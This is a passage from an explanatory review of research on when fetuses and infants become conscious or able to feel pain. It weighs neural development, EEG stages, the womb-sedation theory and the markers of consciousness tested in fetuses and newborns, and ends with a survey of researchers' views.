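Dominsky and Solt (2026), in *Fetal Pain*, accept that the subplate weakens a simple choice between "cortex" and "no pain", but they point out that nobody has shown it to be sufficient for conscious pain. The orderly signals reaching the ferrets' subplate don't show whether the animals hear anything at that stage. A date as early as 12 weeks also depends on when pain signals can first reach the thalamus. Dominsky and Solt put the first reports of pathways carrying these signals from the spinal cord to the thalamus at about 15 weeks, whereas Thill says nerves from the body reach the thalamus by 7 to 8 weeks. If the later date is correct, a 12-week fetus might have fibres running from its thalamus to its subplate but no pain signals to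 send along them.

The best-known evidence that a fetus reacts to injury comes from a group at King's College London in the 1990s. Doctors sometimes have to put a needle into a fetus's blood supply, either through its abdomen, which has nerves, or where the umbilical cord joins the placenta, which has none. In 16 fetuses at 23 to 29 weeks, the group found that a needle through the abdomen was followed by a median rise of 590% in beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids, and 183% in the stress hormone cortisol. Needling the cord had no such effect. In a later trial by the group, giving the fetus fentanyl, an opioid painkiller, reduced the stress response.

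This shows convincingly that the fetus detects harmful stimuli, which is called nociception. Nociception can occur without pain, as it does in patients under general anaesthetic. Falsaperla and colleagues add that among babies born before 32 weeks, those with injuries to the white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, react to painful procedures much as uninjured babies do. They infer that the reactions come from the spinal cord or brainstem with little help from the cortex. Someone who thinks the brainstem can feel would accept this and still think the babies are in pain.

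### Connections between the thalamus and the cortex, at about 24 to 28 weeks

More researchers emphasize the thalamocortical connections than anything earlier. Every sense except smell reaches the cortex through the thalamus, so until these fibres arrive, the cortex is almost completely cut off from the body and the outside world. Frohlich, in *When does the first spark of human consciousness ignite?*, thinks a fetus before this stage is probably in something like deep sleep. He mentions a study of infants under spinal anaesthesia, which blocks most sensation from the body. Their brain activity looked like that of sleep, and a fetal brain is even less mature. In adults, thalamocortical connections also seem to be important in moving between consciousness and unconsciousness, whether through sleep, an anaesthetic or disease.

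The fibres arrive at different times. Among the studies that Falsaperla and colleagues review, three report fibres entering the cortical plate at 23 to 24 weeks and another at 27 to 35. Fibres reach the visual area at 23 to 27 weeks and the auditory area at 24 to 28. Researchers have recorded the touch area responding to a painful stimulus from 25 weeks. Seven of the eight studies used tissue from aborted fetuses, and two of those also used tissue from premature babies who had died. Each brain therefore shows the fibres at only one age, and nobody has followed their growth in a single fetus.

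Thalamocortical fibres keep developing after they arrive, so saying that the connections form at 24 weeks is shorthand for a process that takes at least ten weeks. Lagercrantz and Changeux (2009), in *The Emergence of Human Consciousness*, say that the fibres first connect with the deep layers of the cortex at about 25 weeks and only reach their final destination in a middle layer by full term. They also say that the pathways for pain begin to work at 29 to 30 weeks. Oldham, Mansour L. and Ball (2025), in *Perinatal development of structural thalamocortical connectivity*, used brain scans of 345 infants between 29 and 45 weeks and found that the connections vary along smooth gradients across the brain, which may reflect the order in which they formed.

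Connection to the cortex isn't sufficient for consciousness, because an adult under general anaesthetic has all of these fibres and feels nothing. Falsaperla and colleagues, who think consciousness unlikely before 24 weeks, call the arrival of sensory signals in the cortex "at best a permissive condition". Reissland mentions that some researchers believe the system doesn't work properly until a child is about a year old.

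It is less certain that experience has to wait for the connections, and people who accept the brainstem theory will deny that it does. Frohlich also allows that there might be consciousness without content before 24 weeks, with no sights, sounds, or sense of time or space. He suggests, too, that a fetal brain might contain several separate minds because its parts are so poorly linked. He calls both ideas highly speculative. If he were right about the separate minds, the puzzle about counting subjects in an embryo would also apply to a single fetal brain.

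### Continuous and coordinated activity, at about 28 to 35 weeks

A network might have to be active in the right way as well as connected. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram, or EEG. Mellor, Diesch and Johnson (2010), in *When do Mammalian Young Become Sentient?*, describe six stages that appear in the same order in every young mammal studied so far:

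1. The EEG is silent.
2. Very short bursts of weak activity interrupt the silence.
3. The bursts become longer.
4. Activity is continuous but mixes features of different kinds of sleep.
5. Two kinds of sleep alternate, one with rapid eye movements (REM sleep) and one without.
6. Periods of sleep alternate with periods of conscious wakefulness.

Mellor and colleagues argue that an animal is unconscious through the first five stages. A human fetus reaches the fifth at 30 to 32 weeks, about 75% to 80% of the way through pregnancy, and they think its brain is already mature enough for consciousness at that point.

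Slightly later, at about 34 to 35 weeks, activity in the left and right hemispheres becomes synchronised as long fibres grow between them. Lagercrantz and Changeux emphasise this change because they think information becomes conscious when a network of long-distance fibres makes it available throughout the brain. Koch, in Scientific American, also treats the synchrony as a sign that the brain has begun to work as a whole.

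Mellor's assumption that the fifth stage is unconscious is questionable. Adults often dream in REM sleep, and although a fetus may have nothing to dream about, its EEG alone doesn't show this. Synchrony between the hemispheres isn't a convincing threshold for consciousness either, because people born without the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, are plainly conscious.

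These patterns also develop gradually. The bursts that an EEG picks up at 24 weeks become longer, and the gaps between them become shorter. Sal-Sarria and colleagues say that a fetus alternates between active and quiet sleep by 28 weeks, while Lagercrantz and Changeux put well-defined sleep states at about 32 weeks. About seven weeks pass between the first alternation and the synchronisation of the hemispheres.

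### Birth and the theory that the womb keeps the fetus asleep

On most of these accounts, a fetus near term has the brain it needs to be conscious. Mellor and colleagues agree, but like Koch they think the womb keeps the fetus unconscious until birth. They list several substances that inhibit the fetal brain. Adenosine and prostaglandin D2 promote sleep. The steroids allopregnanolone and pregnanolone act as anaesthetics and painkillers, and the placenta also supplies a peptide (a small protein-like molecule) that inhibits the brain. Warmth, floating and the soft touch of the womb add to the effect.

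Keeping the fetus asleep would save oxygen. An active brain uses a lot of it, and a fetus can't breathe harder to get more. In sheep, a mature fetus's brain uses about 40% less oxygen than a newborn lamb's. If a contraction during labour completely closes the umbilical cord, the fetus's EEG goes flat within 60 to 90 seconds, and its cortex then uses at least 95% less oxygen. Activity usually returns to normal once the contraction has passed.

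According to the theory, this protection ends at birth, when the first breaths raise the level of oxygen in the brain above anything it reached in the womb. The extra oxygen removes the inhibition by adenosine, which had overridden everything else. Cold air, hard surfaces, light, noise and the baby's own noradrenaline can then rouse the brain, and consciousness appears "over minutes or hours".

Much of the evidence comes from sheep. Koch describes an experiment in which closing a fetal lamb's umbilical cord, while supplying oxygen by other means, made the lamb move and breathe continuously. This suggests something from the placenta had been suppressing both. Pinching a sleeping newborn lamb wakes it, but Lagercrantz and Changeux report that pinching a fetal lamb makes it less active.

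The Swedish paediatrician Hugo Lagercrantz has focused on noradrenaline. Vaginal delivery causes a surge of stress hormones in the baby, and in newborn rats the brain's turnover of noradrenaline rises two- to threefold, probably because the locus coeruleus has become active. A human baby typically stays awake for about two hours after delivery, eyes wide open and pupils large, and then sleeps for most of the next few days. *The emergence of consciousness* (Lagercrantz, 2014) concludes that a newborn is conscious "at a minimal level", aware of its body, itself and, to some extent, the outside world. The surge may well help to wake the baby, but passage through the birth canal can't be essential, since babies delivered by planned caesarean also open their eyes and cry.

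The effect of the neurotransmitter GABA also changes at about this time. In adults GABA mainly quietens neurons, but in the fetus it mainly excites them. Lagercrantz and Changeux say this effect switches shortly before or around birth, depending on the area of the brain, and that the mother's oxytocin causes a temporary switch during delivery. Frohlich thinks the change can take weeks or months after birth. In principle, a brain without enough inhibition might be unable to sustain the complex activity that usually goes with consciousness. But Frohlich isn't convinced the change matters, partly because his group found that the complexity of brain activity falls as the brain matures.

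### Whether a fetus ever wakes up

The view that consciousness begins at birth requires the fetus to stay unconscious more or less without exception. Even if the womb keeps a fetus asleep nearly all the time, a single conscious hour at 36 weeks would put the onset at 36 weeks.

According to work by the neonatologist Carlo Bellieni and others, reported by Dominsky and Solt, a fetus is awake for 9% to 21% of the time in the last weeks of pregnancy, or about two to five hours a day. These researchers distinguish quiet from active wakefulness, and say that vibrations combined with sound, or the mother's voice, can rouse a fetus. In *Fetal analgesia*, Bellieni, Doheny and colleagues (2024) say the idea that the womb protects against pain has been refuted. They point out that Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, which in 2010 had endorsed the idea that the fetus is continuously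 sedated, no longer mentioned this protection in 2022.

Mellor's group had said almost the opposite in an earlier review, which O&G Magazine quotes as finding "no strong evidence that the fetus is awake, even transiently". That fits Koch's figure of 95% sleep. Part of the conflict may come from the methods, since the human figures are based on behaviour, such as eye and body movements, while the EEG evidence comes largely from sheep. A fetus with open eyes and moving limbs might look awake without being so, and a human fetus might wake more than a fetal lamb does.

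Dominsky and Solt also doubt that the concentrations of these chemicals can show whether a fetus is sedated. An amount of a steroid that would sedate the mother might affect her fetus quite differently, because the effect depends on which receptors the fetus's brain has and how they are connected. They conclude that continuous sedation doesn't fit how fetuses behave, but that the chemicals may still dampen arousal and pain. They add that the absence of continuous sedation doesn't mean a fetus is conscious.

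The theory that the womb keeps the fetus unconscious now looks too strong, at least for humans. A weaker version, that a fetus near term is mostly asleep and hard to rouse, is still plausible. It allows for dreaming and brief periods of experience before birth. Sal-Sarria and colleagues accept that birth causes large chemical changes and strong arousal, but they object to treating it as the beginning of mental life because organised brain activity and responsiveness appear well before birth.

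### What babies born early show

A baby born at 30 weeks leaves the womb about ten weeks before its brain reaches the maturity usually present at birth. Comparing it with a fetus of the same age might therefore show what difference the womb makes, and comparing it with a baby born at term might show what difference the brain's maturity makes.

Mellor and colleagues say that babies born after about 30 weeks show increasing signs of conscious perception in their behaviour and EEG. Fetal lambs with similarly mature brains do not cycle between sleep and wakefulness before birth, whether labour comes early or on time. If the two species are comparable, leaving the womb has an effect that brain maturity can't explain.

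But leaving the womb doesn't seem to be enough to start consciousness. According to Lagercrantz and Changeux, a premature baby may open its eyes, make fleeting eye contact with its mother and pull away from things that hurt. They compare its level of consciousness to that of a rat or mouse. But a baby born before 26 weeks keeps its eyes closed and seems to be always asleep, and they suspect that it may not be even minimally conscious. It has been born, taken air into its lungs and been separated from the placenta without clearly waking up.

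Evidence from other mammals supports the same conclusion. Rats are born with very immature brains, and Mellor and colleagues think they can't consciously perceive anything until 10 to 12 days after birth. For the tammar wallaby, which is born after a 28-day pregnancy and then spends months in its mother's pouch, they estimate four to five months. Lambs and calves, whose brains are mature at birth, seem to become conscious within minutes or hours. These estimates rely on the disputed EEG stages as well as on behaviour, but a newborn wallaby's cortex has only two layers of cells, and few people would expect it to become conscious as soon after birth as a lamb does.

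If consciousness needs both a mature enough brain and something to wake it, there is no single age at which it normally begins. Suppose two babies are conceived on the same day, but one is born at 30 weeks and the other at 40. On Mellor's account, the first might become conscious ten weeks before the second. The date of birth might make little difference to when either becomes conscious on the brainstem account.

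Thill argues from the treatment of premature babies that fetuses can feel pain earlier. Doctors treat babies born before 24 weeks as able to feel pain, and a fetus of the same age has much the same brain and reacts to injury in similar ways. She finds it paradoxical that some medical organisations deny that the fetus can feel pain. The comparison is a good reason not to decide the question by birth alone. But it doesn't show which group doctors are wrong about, if either, and giving a baby pain relief is sensible even when nobody is sure that the baby feels pain.

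Premature birth is also a flawed experiment because very premature babies are usually ill, and many receive powerful drugs. Thill mentions that those who have spent at least 40 days in intensive care show stronger brain responses to painful stimuli than healthy newborns of the same corrected age, so life outside the womb soon changes the brains researchers want to compare.

### Whether any of these events happens in an instant

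Birth is the most sudden of the candidates, but labour takes hours and the baby emerges gradually. The first breath is quicker, but it only begins the process that Mellor and colleagues describe, in which oxygen builds up in the brain and the effect of adenosine fades. The newborn's brain also keeps making some of the anaesthetic steroids for a few days, in decreasing amounts, which may dull pain from any delivery injuries.

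Smaller events inside the slow ones don't seem to give a sharp starting point either. Presumably some fibre from the thalamus is the first to form a working connection with a cell in the cortex. But that connection also takes time to assemble, and, as in Roelofs's case of the joined brains, one connection seems too small to make the difference between being conscious and not. An EEG becomes continuous as the silent gaps close, so the date a researcher gives for this depends on how short a gap they ignore.

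Many of the researchers conclude that consciousness arrives gradually. Lagercrantz and Changeux call its development "progressive, stepwise". Reissland denies that it is all-or-nothing and would rather ask which elements of consciousness a fetus has at each stage. Gradual anatomical development doesn't establish this by itself, because a gradual process can produce a sudden change, as when steadily warming water comes to the boil.

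Frohlich also expects consciousness to emerge gradually, but he insists that it must have a first moment, like the first photon from a light bulb as someone slowly turns up the dial. The bulb has a first moment of light because light comes in units and a single photon is already light. But hair comes in units too, and a person who loses it one strand at a time may have no first moment of baldness. Frohlich's claim therefore depends on whether some smallest change in the brain is enough, by itself, to bring a definite experience with it.

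## Tests for consciousness in fetuses and newborns

Researchers also study when fetuses and babies first show the markers that track consciousness in adults, because knowing when each part of the brain develops doesn't establish which part's development gives rise to experience. The earliest such evidence comes from fetuses of about 35 weeks. Its value depends on whether a test developed with adults still works on a much less mature brain.

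### Carrying a marker over from adults to babies

The usual way to find out whether someone heard a sound is to ask them, but babies can't answer or follow an instruction such as "squeeze my hand". Passos-Ferreira (2024), in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?*, describes an alternative. Researchers first look for a response that accompanies adults' reports of what they experienced. They then look for the same response in people who can't report anything, such as patients with severe brain damage. If it seems to work as a marker of consciousness in those patients, they try it on babies.

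A marker of consciousness may appear in someone who isn't conscious, or fail to appear in someone who is. Suppose a response occurs in 60% of conscious adults and 5% of unconscious ones. Finding it in a patient multiplies the odds that the patient is conscious by 12 (60 divided by 5), while failing to find it only cuts the odds to about two-fifths of what they were (40 divided by 95). Speech is an extreme case, because a person who describes a headache is almost certainly conscious, but silence is very weak evidence that someone isn't. Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, therefore judge a marker that babies show by how rarely it occurs without consciousness, and one they don't show by how rarely consciousness occurs without it.

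For babies, nobody knows either percentage. Researchers have to assume that the response and consciousness go together in an immature brain as they do in a mature one, and this could be false in several ways. A simple circuit in a baby's brain might detect a pattern without conscious experience, even if adults detect the same pattern only consciously. A baby might also have experiences but be too slow or too inattentive to produce the response. And many adult experiments compare a person who notices a stimulus with a person who misses it, although both are awake and conscious. A baby who misses a tone could likewise be conscious of something else, such as hunger.

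Frohlich and Bayne are doubtful about behavioural tests, because the best behavioural evidence of consciousness is deliberate action, which needs more control over the body than a young baby has. Babies can look and cry from birth, but these behaviours are hard to interpret. Reissland is more hopeful. Her 2026 review describes experiments in which pregnant women swallowed capsules of powdered carrot or kale while researchers used ultrasound to watch the fetus's face. At 32 and 36 weeks, fetuses exposed to carrot more often made a face resembling laughter, and those exposed to kale more often made one resembling crying. The crying faces became less frequent between the two ages. About three weeks after birth, the babies also made fewer crying faces at the smell they had been exposed to in the womb, whether it was carrot or kale.

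Reissland takes the change as evidence that the response is not just a reflex, and it is good evidence that a fetus remembers flavours. But memory can influence behaviour without conscious experience, and an expression that looks like disgust to an adult needn't come with a feeling of disgust. Frohlich and Bayne see the same difficulty with pain, which they leave out of their list of markers because researchers have no well-confirmed way to tell pain from the mere detection of harm in a fetus or young infant.

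### A test with two tones

The evidence from late pregnancy comes from a listening test that Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced in 2009 for patients with disorders of consciousness. Moser, Schleger and colleagues (2020), in *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of hierarchical rule learning in newborns*, adapted it for babies. It uses two tones of different pitch, here called A and B:

1. The baby hears a sequence of four tones, such as A A A B. The sequence lasts two seconds, and a pause of 1.7 seconds follows.
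2. The same sequence plays 30 times, so that the baby can learn it.
3. Another 180 sequences follow. Three-quarters of them keep to the pattern, but a quarter, scattered unpredictably, are A A A A instead.
4. In a separate block, the researchers make A A A A the usual sequence and A A A B the exception. Each block takes about 13 minutes.

A change of tone within a sequence is a local surprise, and a departure from the usual sequence is a global one.

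| Usual sequence in the block | Sequence just played | Local surprise | Global surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A | A A A A | no | no |
| A A A A | A A A B | yes | yes |
| A A A B | A A A B | yes | no |
| A A A B | A A A A | no | yes |

The test is useful because the four identical tones in the last row are surprising only to a listener who remembers the earlier sequences and expects the last tone to change. The listener has to remember the pattern for several seconds, whereas noticing a B after three As requires a much shorter memory.

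In awake adults, the brain reacts early to a local surprise and then produces a larger wave, the P300, about 300 milliseconds after the sound. Passos-Ferreira points out that the P300 can occur in comatose patients, although Scientific American has described it as a reliable sign of conscious perception. The P300 that follows a global surprise looks like a better marker because, according to her review, it is absent in comatose patients and sleeping adults. It is also absent in adults who are awake but not paying attention, so a baby who doesn't produce it may simply be attending to something else.

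In *A hierarchy of cortical responses to sequence violations in three-month-old infants*, Basirat, Dehaene and Dehaene-Lambertz (2014) found that three-month-olds respond at both levels. The babies were awake, and matching videos kept them attentive. A slow wave followed both kinds of surprise. It resembled the P300 but arrived 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after the sound.

Moser and colleagues then tested younger babies using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They began with 33 infants and obtained usable recordings from 20, who were 13 to 59 days old. The babies' brains clearly reacted to local surprises after 200 to 400 milliseconds. The researchers had planned to look for reactions to global surprises between 800 and 1,000 milliseconds, and they found none in that window.

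They next searched the recordings of the 15 babies who had completed both blocks and found a brief difference at 720 to 745 milliseconds. The difference depended on the baby's state, which they estimated from how much the heart rate varied. The response to global surprises was strong in the third of recordings with the most variable heart rates and absent in the third with the least variable. Each group contained only five babies.

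This evidence is weaker than summaries usually suggest. The planned test failed, and the successful one was exploratory, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. A variable heart rate doesn't show that a baby is awake, since it is also typical of active sleep. If some of the responsive babies were asleep, they did something that sleeping adults apparently can't do, and it would be unclear what the response indicates at that age. All the babies had also heard the test between one and four times before birth, so it wasn't new to them. Still, the pattern fits what Basirat and her colleagues found in attentive babies two months older, and it makes some sense that only an alert baby would learn the rule.

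### The same test before birth

*Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth* (Moser, Schleger and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings of brain activity in fetuses between 25 and 40 weeks. The pregnant women lay against a curved array of 156 magnetic sensors, and a balloon between the sensors and the abdomen delivered tones. The tones were 90 decibels outside the body and about 60 decibels in the womb. Extracting a fetus's brain signals is difficult because its heart and its mother's heart also produce magnetic fields. Of 56 fetuses, 43 gave usable data, some on several occasions.

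The researchers compared the response to the fourth tone with the response to the third. Across all ages, the difference was larger when the sequence broke the block's rule. When they divided the recordings at 35 weeks, only the older group showed the effect (p = 0.011, meaning that a difference this large would arise about once in 90 tries if there were no real effect). Within that group, the effect appeared only in recordings with highly variable heart rates, as it had in the newborns. Moser and colleagues conclude that fetuses in the last weeks of pregnancy may be able to process sounds consciously, and that the result counts against the idea that the womb keeps the fetus permanently sedated.

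The data don't single out 35 weeks, the age since associated with this finding. Moser and colleagues chose it to make the two age groups similar in size, and they warn against treating it as the beginning of consciousness. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another may still be about the same size in both. A direct test found no significant difference in the effect between the age groups (p = 0.14). The researchers also ran many comparisons without correcting for the number, which makes a chance finding more likely.

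The fetuses showed no overall response to local surprises, even though these should be easier to detect than global ones. *Perceptual awareness in human infants* (Dehaene-Lambertz, 2024) reviews what brain imaging and behaviour can show about babies' awareness. Dehaene-Lambertz suggests that a fetus may hear A A A B as one blurred sound instead of four separate tones, and Frohlich and Bayne accept this as possible. The fetus would then have passed the global test by detecting a rare A A A A as a local surprise, a single odd sound among many repetitions of another. Adults can detect such sounds without being conscious of them.

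Passos-Ferreira argues that anyone who accepts the test as evidence of consciousness in newborns should also accept it for fetuses after 35 weeks. That would be right if both groups had shown the same pattern, but the newborns responded to local surprises and the fetuses didn't. The fetal study is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more fetuses and a prediction fixed in advance, but it is weak evidence that a fetus hears the tones.

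*Auditory Rhythm Encoding during the Last Trimester of Human Gestation* (Saadatmehr, Edalati and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression in the developing brain from following a basic beat to following longer patterns nested around it. This makes it more plausible that a brain near term could keep track of two levels of a sequence. The finding doesn't address Dehaene-Lambertz's objection, because following a rhythm may not require hearing it consciously.

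*The functional foetal brain*, a meta-analysis from March 2026, combines studies of fetal responses to sounds and lights. It concludes that fetuses certainly process both in the last trimester. In brain scans, sounds mostly activated the temporal lobes, as they do in adults, but lights activated only frontal regions. In adults, the main areas for vision are at the back of the brain. If the finding is right, researchers can't assume that activity in a given part of a fetus's brain means what it means in an adult.

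Cleaner recordings would also make a repeat of the two-level test more informative. *Enhancing Fetal Brain Imaging*, published in February 2026, presents a way to remove the effects of movement from fetal MEG recordings and tests it on 50 datasets from fetuses between 28 and 39 weeks. Most of the datasets came from earlier experiments with a simpler test, in which one tone occasionally replaced another.

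### Seeing a face that is only just visible

Before the work on newborns, the best-known attempt to find an adult marker of consciousness in babies used pictures. When researchers flash a picture very briefly and follow it with a masking pattern, adults don't see the picture, but they do if it stays up slightly longer. The early response in the brain's visual areas grows steadily with the length of the flash, but a later wave, at about 300 milliseconds, jumps at roughly the point where people start to say they saw something.

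Kouider and colleagues (2013), in *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants*, looked for this jump in 80 infants of 5, 12 and 15 months. They flashed faces for different lengths of time and recorded the infants' EEG. All three age groups showed a late wave that jumped instead of growing steadily as the flashes got longer. In the 12- and 15-month-olds it began at around 750 milliseconds. In the 5-month-olds it was weaker and began at around 900 milliseconds, three times as late as in adults.

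According to Science News' *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies' brains*, some researchers doubted that the wave had anything to do with experience. Their doubt is reasonable, since the babies couldn't report whether they had seen a face, and a sudden jump might also occur in an unconscious process. But the jump came at about the exposure times Kouider and colleagues expected, so the result is more than a chance similarity in shape. It doesn't show when consciousness begins, because they tested no babies younger than five months, and consciousness could have started months earlier.

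The delay need not mean that a five-month-old is less conscious than an adult. Nerve fibres in a baby's brain conduct more slowly, so a baby might see a face just as definitely but later. In a related effect, the attentional blink, people often miss the second of two pictures shown in quick succession because they are still occupied with the first. Frohlich and Bayne cite a procedure in which the blink lasts 200 milliseconds in adults and three-year-olds but 1,200 milliseconds in five-month-olds. In adults, the blink occurs only if they consciously see the first picture, so it might be a marker of consciousness. Passos-Ferreira notes that an unconscious process could be blocked in a similar way, and that some researchers doubt whether babies under six months have a true blink.

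Another visual effect seems to count against consciousness in young babies. If four dots appear around an object and stay on the screen after it disappears, adults often fail to see the object. In experiments Passos-Ferreira describes, the dots didn't affect babies under seven months. Adults are thought to miss the object because the dots disrupt signals travelling back from later visual areas to earlier ones. If young babies lack these signals, and seeing requires them, young babies don't see anything. But they may have a shorter feedback loop that the dots don't disrupt, or seeing may not require feedback. Passos-Ferreira doesn't firmly favour either conclusion, though she thinks the shorter loop is the best reply for supporters of the feedback theory. It would be odd to conclude that babies see nothing from an experiment in which they seem to take in more than adults do.

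### Brain networks and combined senses

*Consciousness in the cradle*, the 2023 review by Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues, relies on four kinds of marker, which concern the response to global surprises, attention, large brain networks, and the combining of different senses.

The default mode network is a set of brain areas that become active when people daydream or think about themselves. In adults, its activity tends to fall when networks that deal with the outside world become active, and vice versa. This alternation weakens under anaesthesia and after severe brain damage, and it returns when patients recover consciousness.

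A 2007 study did not find the network in infants, and a 2009 study described it as "primitive and incomplete" at two weeks. Hu, Cusack and Naci (2022), in *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness*, then found both the network and the alternation in nearly 300 full-term newborns and in 73 premature babies scanned at around their due dates. Frohlich and Bayne also mention a study that found coordinated activity in parts of the network at 37 weeks of gestation.

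Hu and colleagues say that newborns have key features of the brain network that gives rise to awareness, but that the network must still change substantially to resemble an adult's. This is evidence about whether newborns have the capacity for consciousness, not about when consciousness begins. Even in adults, Passos-Ferreira says, the network's connections can apparently be present without consciousness, and consciousness can occur without them.

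The test for combined senses uses an illusion called the McGurk effect. An adult who hears "ba" while watching someone's lips form "ga" usually hears "da". If experimenters keep the moving lips out of the adult's awareness by flashing other images into one eye, the illusion disappears. Babies show the effect consistently from five months and less consistently from four. Adults combine some sights and sounds unconsciously, so the argument depends on this particular illusion requiring conscious sight. The test also can't show that a newborn without the illusion is unconscious, because the newborn may lack it from having had too little practice with speech.

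### Complexity, and disturbing the brain to measure it

All the tests so far look for a response to a particular stimulus or for a particular network, but another approach is to measure how complex the brain's activity is. In adults, activity tends to be more varied during wakefulness than in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. One way to measure this variety is to see how far a computer can compress the recording, because a signal that keeps changing compresses much less than a simple repeating wave.

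Frohlich and Bayne review several studies of this kind in infants. Complexity is generally higher in active sleep, the counterpart of adult REM sleep, than in quiet sleep. It also increases gradually around the time of birth, which would fit a gradual emergence of consciousness soon afterwards. But Frohlich and other researchers found that the complexity of fetuses' responses to sounds fell as the fetuses grew older, especially in males. The researchers had reduced each recording to a single signal over time, so they couldn't measure how activity differed between parts of the brain.

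The two trends may not contradict each other, because they concern different things. Complexity is also a flawed marker, because random noise is hard to compress too. An immature brain might respond untidily to a sound and score high, then score lower as it matures and its responses become more orderly. The fall would then show only that the brain was becoming better organised.

The perturbational complexity index avoids some of this trouble. An experimenter sends a magnetic pulse through an adult's skull, which directly disturbs a patch of cortex, and records the response across the rest of it. In an unconscious brain the disturbance typically dies out nearby or spreads as a uniform wave, while in a conscious one it travels widely and produces different activity in different places. The index is high only if the response is widespread and varied, and averaging over many pulses removes much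 of the noise. Frohlich and Bayne call it extremely accurate in adults across wakefulness, sleep, anaesthesia and brain damage.

They also say that using magnetic pulses on a very young brain would be unethical. Frohlich, Bayne and colleagues (2023), in *Not with a “zap” but with a “beep”*, propose replacing the pulse with a sound or another sensory stimulus. The recording and the calculation would be much the same. By late 2024, researchers were working on the full version, which uses recordings from many sensors, but had not yet carried it out in babies.

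A beep is an imperfect substitute for a pulse because the pulse acts on the cortex directly, whereas a sound has to get there through the ear and the thalamus. A low score could therefore mean that the baby was unconscious, that its hearing was immature, or that it was used to the beep. Researchers would also have to decide what score counts as conscious. For adults, they can set the threshold using people who later say whether they were dreaming. Babies can't give such reports, and there is no particular reason to expect the adult threshold to suit a brain with far fewer long connections.

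Smell might provide another test. Patients with brain damage who change their sniffing in response to an odour are often conscious or about to recover consciousness. Newborns prefer the smell of their mother's breast, so Frohlich and Bayne suggest simultaneously measuring newborns' sniffing and the complexity of their brain responses.

### Whether several weak markers add up

Since every marker has weaknesses, Bayne and his co-authors look for agreement among many of them. If markers validated in different ways all appear at about the same age, it would be a surprising coincidence if none were related to consciousness. Spalding (2025), in *What Is Consciousness, And When Does It Develop?*, recalls a comparison by Bayne and the philosopher Nicholas Shea. In the 1980s, doctors had no test for hepatitis C, but they noticed that certain signs kept occurring together, inferred a common cause,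 and later found the virus.

The virus existed whether or not doctors could detect it, and it explained why the signs went together. Consciousness may explain its markers in the same way, but so could improvements in attention, memory or long-range connections as a baby's brain matures. Several markers might appear at five months because one of these had developed far enough, even if experience had begun long before or had yet to begin. Four markers that share such a cause are weaker evidence of consciousness than four independent ones.

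The ages don't agree closely, either. The network appears by about birth, the response to global surprises somewhere between late pregnancy and three months, and the attentional blink and the McGurk effect at around five months. From this evidence, Frohlich and Bayne cautiously conclude that babies are probably conscious by five months. They think brief periods of consciousness at or soon after birth are plausible, but consider anything earlier speculative.

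The philosopher Henry Taylor and the psychologist Andrew Bremner like the method but object to the choice of markers. In *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness* (2024), they say that other markers suggest a late onset. According to Medical Xpress (2024), these include pointing things out to other people, intentional control of behaviour and explicit memory of events. Babies usually start to point around their first birthday. If researchers had started with these markers, the cluster would have formed much later.

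Frohlich and Bayne's distinction between the two kinds of error is a good answer to the argument from pointing. A paralysed adult can't point but may be fully conscious, so the absence of pointing in a three-month-old is poor evidence that the baby feels nothing. The absence of explicit memory is poor evidence too, because people can have an experience and completely forget it. The late markers may well confirm consciousness in a one-year-old without their absence counting against it in a newborn. They would support a late onset only if consciousness rarely occurred without them, and the evidence from adults gives little reason to think so.

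Taylor and Bremner's more general point is harder to answer. Bremner suggests that some markers may form an early cluster and others a later one, or that markers may appear continuously throughout gestation and early life. If the early signs are spread evenly over a year, researchers can't use agreement between markers to date the start of consciousness, and they have no obvious way to weight them. Taylor and Bremner still recommend gathering as many markers as possible and looking for clusters, so they disagree only about what the search will find. Bayne told New Scientist in 2025 that a decisive test, something like a thermometer for consciousness, was still "a million miles away".

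*The forgotten body* (2024), a letter, makes the separate complaint that the 2023 review tacitly assumes activity in the cortex is all that consciousness requires. The complaint has some force, since every brain marker on the list involves the cortex. Anyone who thinks the brainstem can produce feelings will expect experience to begin before any of these markers appear, and the markers can't disprove that view. To test it, researchers would need a marker that works in adults and depends on the brainstem or the body.

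### What researchers make of the evidence

In the survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 75% of respondents said newborns are typically conscious, 9% said they aren't, and 16% were agnostic or gave another answer. The share who said newborns are conscious was 66% among neuroscientists, 79% among psychologists and 83% among philosophers. Most respondents thought newborns have sensory experiences (87%) and emotional experiences (87%), but fewer thought they have an experience of acting (35%) or conscious thought (24%).

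Respondents from different fields chose broadly similar periods for the onset of consciousness. The last column covers the 55 respondents who had written about infants, whatever their field.

| Onset of consciousness | Everyone | Neuroscientists | Philosophers | Psychologists | Have written about infants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 weeks of gestation | 13% | 12% | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Around or after 24 weeks, before birth | 44% | 38% | 53% | 44% | 45% |
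| At birth | 10% | 13% | 7% | 11% | 18% |
| First six months after birth | 13% | 14% | 8% | 18% | 18% |
| Around six months or later | 6% | 9% | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Agnostic or other | 14% | 14% | 17% | 14% | 7% |

None of the differences between fields was statistically significant after Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers corrected for the number of comparisons. The 2023 review described opinion as ranging from about 24 weeks of gestation to the first birthday. In the survey, more people chose a time before 24 weeks of gestation than a time after six months of age, so the late view is less popular than the review suggests.

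Respondents trusted markers more than theories. When asked for the best guide to infant consciousness, with more than one answer allowed, 60% chose behavioural markers, 59% neural markers and 30% theories of consciousness. Yet 44% put the onset in late pregnancy, when the only marker that comes close to direct evidence is the doubtful response to global surprises. Many of these respondents probably relied on the date when the thalamus connects with the cortex, which matters only according to some theories.

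The survey also can't show how many respondents think consciousness has no exact beginning, because it offered no option for a gradual or indeterminate start.

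## What theories of consciousness imply about the start

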